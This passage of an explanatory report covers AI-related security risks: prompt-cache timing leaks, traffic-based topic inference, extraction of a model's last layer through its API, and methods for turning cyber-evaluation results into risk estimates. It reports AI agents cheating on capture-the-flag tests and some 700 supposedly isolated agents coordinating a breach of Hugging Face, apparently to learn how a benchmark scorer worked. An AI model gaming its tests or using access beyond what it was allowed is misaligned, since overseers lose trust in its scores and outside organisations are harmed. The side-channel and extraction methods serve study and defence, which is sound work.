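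In a third case, the timing test missed a cache. DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing stored prompts, but its response times did not differ measurably. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a cache, although an attacker who relies on timing would gain little from a cache that doesn't measurably change response times. DeepSeek also kept each user's cache separate.

Some positive results also need qualification. The search models at OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure revealed their caches only after the first account had sent the prompt 25 times, probably because each service spreads requests over several servers with separate caches. If a host assigns requests at random to *s* servers, and the first account sends the prompt *V* times, the second account reaches a server that has stored it with probability

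1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*V*

With ten servers, the probability is 10% after one request and 93% after 25. Someone who sends a confidential document only once is therefore less exposed than the test's positive result might suggest.

An attacker can use this leak to confirm a guess about someone's prompt, but not to read the prompt directly. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts token by token because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token. Each attempt also risked caching the guess itself. Detection was unreliable for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The risk is probably greatest for long standard forms with a few private details, where an attacker already knows most of the text.

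Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. The researchers recommend a separate cache for each user. This should keep most of the savings from caching, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning.

Customers can now run a similar check themselves. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) provides a small tool and a guide for testing a provider, and reports that a cached prompt can be 10 to 40 times faster to process than a new one. A provider can change its caching at any time, so the 2024 results can't replace a new test.

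### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the network packets that carry them. Many chat services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so a packet's size reveals the token's approximate length. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network can record these sizes and times without breaking the encryption.

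In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the pattern reveals the topic. They recorded their own traffic with 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

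The quality of such a program depends on its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall, the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combine these into one score, on which random guessing would get about 50% and a perfect program 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for a model from Amazon.

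The leak depends partly on which company hosts the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4% when Microsoft did. A customer who wants to know how much a conversation reveals therefore needs test results for the host as well as the model's name.

Real surveillance would be harder than the experiment, because very few conversations concern any one sensitive topic. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, a program with recall *r* that wrongly flags a share *f* of the others has a precision of

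*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*)

McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an observer could find at least 20% of the target conversations with a precision of 100%. This projection is fragile. If they tested each program on a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm would make *f* about 0.043%. At a recall of 50%, precision would then be 10.5%, which matches the projected figure for four of the models. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the program raised no false alarms among a few thousand conversations, too few to show what would happen among millions. They advise a cautious reading, though they also expect that an attacker with more data could do better.

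They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. The researchers tested three defences:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filler of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
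| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI and Microsoft chose random filler. McDonald and Bar Or judge that this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, even though it lowers the attack's score by less than five points. Their projections give this view some support. Before any fix, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, yet an observer trying to find a tenth of the target conversations would have had a precision of 2.3%, meaning that about 98 of every 100 people flagged would have been talking about something else. Fake messages give similar protection but double or triple the amount of traffic.

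### Recovering part of a model through its API

A model's answers depend on its weights, so a customer who can only send prompts can sometimes work out part of the weights from the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovering the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

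*z* = *Wx*

Here *x* is the list of *h* internal numbers, *z* is the list of *l* scores, and *W* is the layer's table of weights, with *l* rows and *h* columns. If *h* were 2 and *l* were 3, every possible list of scores would lie on a flat plane in three-dimensional space. After seeing two lists that point in different directions, an observer could write any further list as a combination of them. In a real model, this takes *h* lists, so an observer can find *h*, the model's width, by counting how many are needed. The same lists also reveal *W*, except for an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

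The APIs didn't return all the scores, but customers could reconstruct them using two optional settings. Carlini and colleagues carried out the last-layer part of the attack only on ada and babbage, so the last-layer costs below for the other models are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
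| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, confirmed the results were correct, and asked the researchers not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

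The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights (about 131 million), roughly 2% of the total. Nobody could run the model with these weights alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of copying a model through queries, but for mathematically simpler models than those companies sell.

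Even so, small leaks can reveal design secrets. The caching audit by Gu and colleagues showed that OpenAI's search model very probably processes each token using only the tokens before it, which OpenAI had not published. Otherwise, the service couldn't have reused its work on the beginning of one prompt for another with a different ending. A competitor could also train its own model on another model's answers, which requires no flaw in the API. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack adds much to that threat.

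## Estimating real-world risk from the test results

When a model completes a simulated attack or a host passes a penetration test, officials usually want to know how much damage to expect. That depends on the test result, but also on who can use the model, how often they attack, which organisations they target and what those organisations could lose. Evaluators have to find this additional information outside the test.

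### Hazard, frequency and consequence

A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability evaluation does only the first of these three tasks and part of the second. For example, testing whether a model can write exploits identifies a hazard, and the success rate indicates how reliably the model could write them. The test doesn't measure whether attackers would want to use the model this way or how much harm they would do.

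Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. They expect more harm if the tool appeals to capable and destructive groups, makes new kinds of attack possible or lets more people become attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that had less effect than expected is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, so a large increase in phishing seemed likely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. However, the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. An independent count of phishing fell suddenly that year, after a service that gave away web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the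 number of attacks. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincingly a model writes may measure the wrong skill.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The number of reported attacks doesn't show how many victims fell for them, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

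Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worked through a complete assessment of one hazard, the use of a chatbot as an attacker's assistant. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask without revealing a malicious purpose, such as how to search a Linux system for API keys. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of the questions, with accuracy from 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because the attacker already had to know what to ask, and the answers sped up familiar techniques without allowing a dramatic increase in scale. They said they might become more concerned if an open-weight model without refusals became much more accurate. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so the judgement is out of date even if the method is sound.

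One could object that evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. The models' success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, surprised even AISI, which is a point in favour of broad testing.

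Cost is one of the easier adoption factors to calculate. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, it is profitable on average when

*p* > *c* / *G*

If an attempt cost $168, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and a successful attack earned $10,000, a criminal would break even at a success rate of 1.7%. Real criminals also pay for servers, stolen passwords and help with moving money, which raises the required rate. But a model that fails most of the time can still be attractive to them if attempts are cheap.

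### A minimum for skill, with barriers still to cross

AISI wrote that readers should treat its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Because the models did original research during the test, AISI believes their capabilities probably exceed what it has reported. A model that succeeds in a test has at least the skill that the test required, so the test being artificial is not a good reason to dismiss the score.

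That reasoning fails if the model succeeded by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found all five models it examined on capture-the-flag tasks broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. How much this inflates a score depends on the kind of cheating. An agent that finds the answer online has shown little skill, while one that breaks into the testing software has attacked a real system, though not the intended target. Evaluators therefore need to examine the successful runs before they call a score a minimum.

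A test result that shows the minimum skill a model has also doesn't show the minimum harm it would cause. AISI's statement, quoted by Mathur, lists the obstacles between a controlled test and effective use by a real attacker: the provider's safeguards and monitoring, the need to gain initial access to the victim's network, and the need to avoid or outpace the people defending it. AISI had already said in May 2026, as Help Net Security reported, that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

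The probability of a successful attack is the probability of passing all of these barriers. Suppose a criminal has a 30% chance of getting a closed model to cooperate, a 20% chance of entering a particular company's network and a 50% chance of finishing before the defenders react. The model always succeeds once inside, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. The overall probability is then

0.30 × 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.03

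or 3%, even though the model's score on the range was 100%.

A 3% chance of success per company can still be serious if the criminal attacks 100 companies. If the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be 95% (1 − 0.97^100). But a jailbreak that works once will probably work again, and one that fails will probably fail again. If a single jailbreak result applies to all 100 attacks, there is a 70% chance of no breaches and a 30% chance of about ten. The average is three breaches in both cases, but the outcome is much less predictable when the safeguards act as a single barrier.

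### Finding the expensive stages of an attack

Google DeepMind's approach is to ask where AI would make attacks cheaper. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, divide an attack into seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance:** gathering information about the target.
2. **Weaponization:** preparing the malicious code.
3. **Delivery:** getting the code to the victim.
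4. **Exploitation:** using a flaw to run the code.
5. **Installation:** making the attacker's access last.
6. **Command and control:** directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. **Actions on objectives:** stealing data, causing damage or doing whatever else the attacker came for.

To find out which attacks matter in practice, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and a large collection of other incidents, all catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They prioritised attacks that were both likely and severe, and chose seven representative types. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type, the stages where attackers usually struggle. A stage can be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of time, labour or specialised knowledge, or because it is hard to repeat against many victims.

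Rodriguez and colleagues compare their selection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The idea can be written as a formula. If stage *i* accounts for a share *wᵢ* of an attack's cost, and AI multiplies the cost of that stage by *rᵢ*, the new cost as a share of the old one is

Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

Suppose developing an exploit accounts for 60% of the cost of an attack and writing a deceptive email for 2%. If AI cut the cost of the email by 90%, the total cost would fall by only 1.8%, whereas the same cut for the exploit would lower the total by 54%. The exploit would then account for just 13% of the new total, so further progress in exploit writing would save little, and another stage would become the bottleneck. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

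The researchers built a benchmark of 50 new challenges covering several stages of an attack, including some that other tests often neglect, such as evading detection and keeping access to a compromised machine. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hardest. That score is now out of date, but the method of choosing the tasks is still useful. A high score in reverse engineering gives a company little guidance on what to protect, whereas evidence that AI makes it easier to evade detection gives the company a reason to improve its monitoring.

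The framework depends on which incidents Google could observe. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a model provider, so the catalogue may miss some of their activity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect such attacks to become less visible to developers as open-weight models improve. A fall in an attack's cost also doesn't show how many more attacks will follow, because some criminals may prefer to keep the savings.

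### How much AI helped people in a trial

A model's own score doesn't show how much the model would help a person using it. To measure this help, which researchers call uplift, AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised controlled trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI tools. The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

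The participants came from different skill tiers, all below expert attacker. The main measure was whether they completed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a whole operation.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

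Most of the estimates for completing whole chains were not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial provides little information about uplift on difficult operations.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect a trial of this size could detect. Suppose there were two equal skill tiers, with about 39 novices using AI and 39 working without it, and about half of them completed the chain. The standard error of the difference would be

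√(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points. The 95% interval around the novices' 18-point gain would run from −4 to +40 points, so AI might have made no difference or might have helped enormously. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would have an even larger standard error, of about 16 points. The trial gives only a hint that AI helps novices more than people with technical skills.

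The speed results are also limited because they include only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate AI's benefit.

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the models seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than an advantage at every step. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's terms, AI might then increase risk mainly by bringing in new attackers. Even if most of them failed, defenders would have more attempts to deal with.

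In the trial, safeguards refused a request from half of the roughly 78 participants with AI (about 39 people), and 40% of those refused (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help available from models with their refusals on. A person using an open-weight model without refusals might have gained more.

The trial's results are consistent with the later success of the Astra models, since those models are much more capable than the ones in the trial and attacked Zero Energy without human help. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A new trial would have to include autonomous attacks, since a novice who can hand over the whole attack needs much less onboarding.

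### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

The NCSC, which had helped review Zero Energy's security, published its interpretation alongside AISI's results in December 2026. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh's warning that the results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". They also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team of defenders. However, Haigh points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC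 commonly sees.

Haigh's conclusion combines AISI's test of the models on one network with the NCSC's view of how other British networks compare with it. Neither body has published an estimate of the share of networks that the models could compromise, so "some share" could mean a small minority of companies or a large number.

Zero Energy largely left out the task of getting into the network from outside, but the NCSC's incident records show how attackers do it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. A range that started agents outside the network and included these routes would give a better estimate of how often a model could get in.

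In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. It supported the victims in 337 cases, 80 of which were nationally significant. These figures are a starting point for estimating the frequency and consequences of attacks, although many attacks go unreported and the total includes attacks that did not use AI.

AI-assisted attacks seem to have become more common since then. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Greater attention could explain part of the increase, since victims who suspect AI are more likely to mention it. The reports are still more direct evidence that attackers use AI than any benchmark score is.

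According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. If so, the number of attacks should increase sooner than their purpose changes. The harm from each attack could also grow if faster intruders get further before anyone stops them.

Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the Astra models' level in cyber tasks during 2027, because AISI reports that open-weight releases are four to six months behind the best closed models, down from the six to ten months it found in 2025. However, AISI cautioned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 2027 date is therefore an extrapolation, but a company that waited for confirmation would have little time left to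 prepare.

Haigh advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. These measures make sense even if his forecast is wrong, because they also protect against human attackers.

### What the breach of Hugging Face can reveal

A real break-in lacks the artificial conditions of a cyber range, but it is harder to interpret. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

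METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal its answers. The Decoder had earlier described the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark solution.

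The breach shows that these agents could defeat the defences Hugging Face had at the time, but it cannot by itself show whether the agents were unusually strong or the defences unusually weak. Suppose an observer initially considers four combinations of agent and defence strength equally likely, and assigns each a chance of ending in a breach. The last column gives each combination's probability once she learns that a breach has occurred.

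| Attacker | Target | Chance of a breach | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Easy to break into | 90% | 25% | 59% |
| Strong | Hard to break into | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Weak | Easy to break into | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Weak | Hard to break into | 2% | 25% | 1% |

The breach raises the probability of a strong attacker from 50% to 79%, and it does the same for the probability of an easy target. It therefore supports both explanations equally.

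The observer needs separate evidence about either the attacker or the target to learn more about the other. The probability of a strong attacker would rise to 94% (0.30 / 0.32) if an independent assessment found that the target had been hard to break into, and fall to 75% (0.90 / 1.20) if it found that the target had been easy. Evaluators could also test the same agents on a range with known defences, or ask human testers to attack a copy of the target as it was in July.

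By OpenAI's account, the agents in the incident used a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face could not have patched a flaw that nobody had reported, so this step suggests that the agents were skilled. Their later movement between systems depended more on how well Hugging Face had separated its machines and limited the machines' permissions.

The number of agents also complicates the comparison. If 700 agents had worked independently, each would have needed only a 0.33% chance of success for a 90% chance that at least one got in. These agents shared information, so the calculation does not describe what happened, but it shows that a weak attacker can look strong if it makes enough attempts. A company that faced one agent with a small budget would be at much lower risk.

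The harm depended on the agents' aim as well as their access. The agents were apparently looking for information about a test. A criminal with the same access might have tried to alter the AI models that Hugging Face distributes, or to sell stolen data, so the actual damage is a poor guide to what a different intruder could have done.

### An illustrative estimate

The parts of a risk estimate fit together in a simple formula for the expected number of breaches in a year:

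*B* = *A* × *n* × *g* × Σ *wₖsₖ*

Here *A* is the number of attackers who have access to a model and want to use it, *n* is the number of attempts each makes, and *g* is the share of attempts that the provider's safeguards fail to stop. Targets fall into classes according to how secure they are. A share *wₖ* of attempts is aimed at class *k*, where the model succeeds with probability *sₖ*.

Suppose 200 attackers each make 50 attempts, and the safeguards fail to stop 20% of them. This leaves 2,000 attempts. At present, 50% of the targets have weak security, 40% have ordinary security and 10% have strong security. An older model succeeds against 10%, 1% and 0.1% of these classes respectively, and a newer one against 40%, 10% and 1%. For the newer model, the expected number of breaches is

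2,000 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 482

Now suppose most of the weakly protected organisations improve, so that only 10% of targets are weak and 80% are ordinary. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how they combine.

| | Present security | Improved security |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 108 breaches | 36 breaches |
| **Newer model** | 482 breaches | 242 breaches |

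A capability evaluation helps estimate the success rates *sₖ*, which change when a new model appears. A service assessment helps place an organisation in one of the classes, and that placement changes when the organisation improves its defences. An organisation can also apply the same formula to itself. If it expects 20 attempts a year and the safeguards fail to stop four of them, the newer model would cause an average of 1.6 breaches a year at weak security, 0.4 at ordinary security and 0.04 at strong security, although the model's score would be the same in all three cases.

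Access can matter as much as either factor. If someone released an equally capable open-weight model and all the attackers switched to it, *g* would rise from 20% to 100%. The newer model would then cause 2,410 breaches at the present level of security instead of 482. More people might also become attackers, which would increase *A*.

To estimate harm, an analyst also needs the loss from each breach, and an average can be misleading. If 480 of the 482 breaches cost $50,000 each and the other two cost $50 million each, the two large breaches account for 81% of the $124 million total. An assessment that counted only successful attacks would miss most of the risk. A hospital or power company may therefore need to prepare for an attack it considers unlikely.

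The least certain inputs usually come from outside the tests. After a dozen runs, the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy starts at 74%, so the rate is known to within a factor of about 1.4. But the number of capable people who would use such a model for crime could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten. So another hundred runs on the same range would hardly improve the estimate of harm, while better incident reports, or tests on networks with different defences, might improve it a great deal.

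The security of an AI company's hosting service can affect several factors at once. If intruders steal the weights of a closed model, more attackers may gain access to it and the provider's filters no longer apply, so both *A* and *g* rise. The organisations these attackers target then face a higher risk, even though their own security and the model's capability score have not changed.
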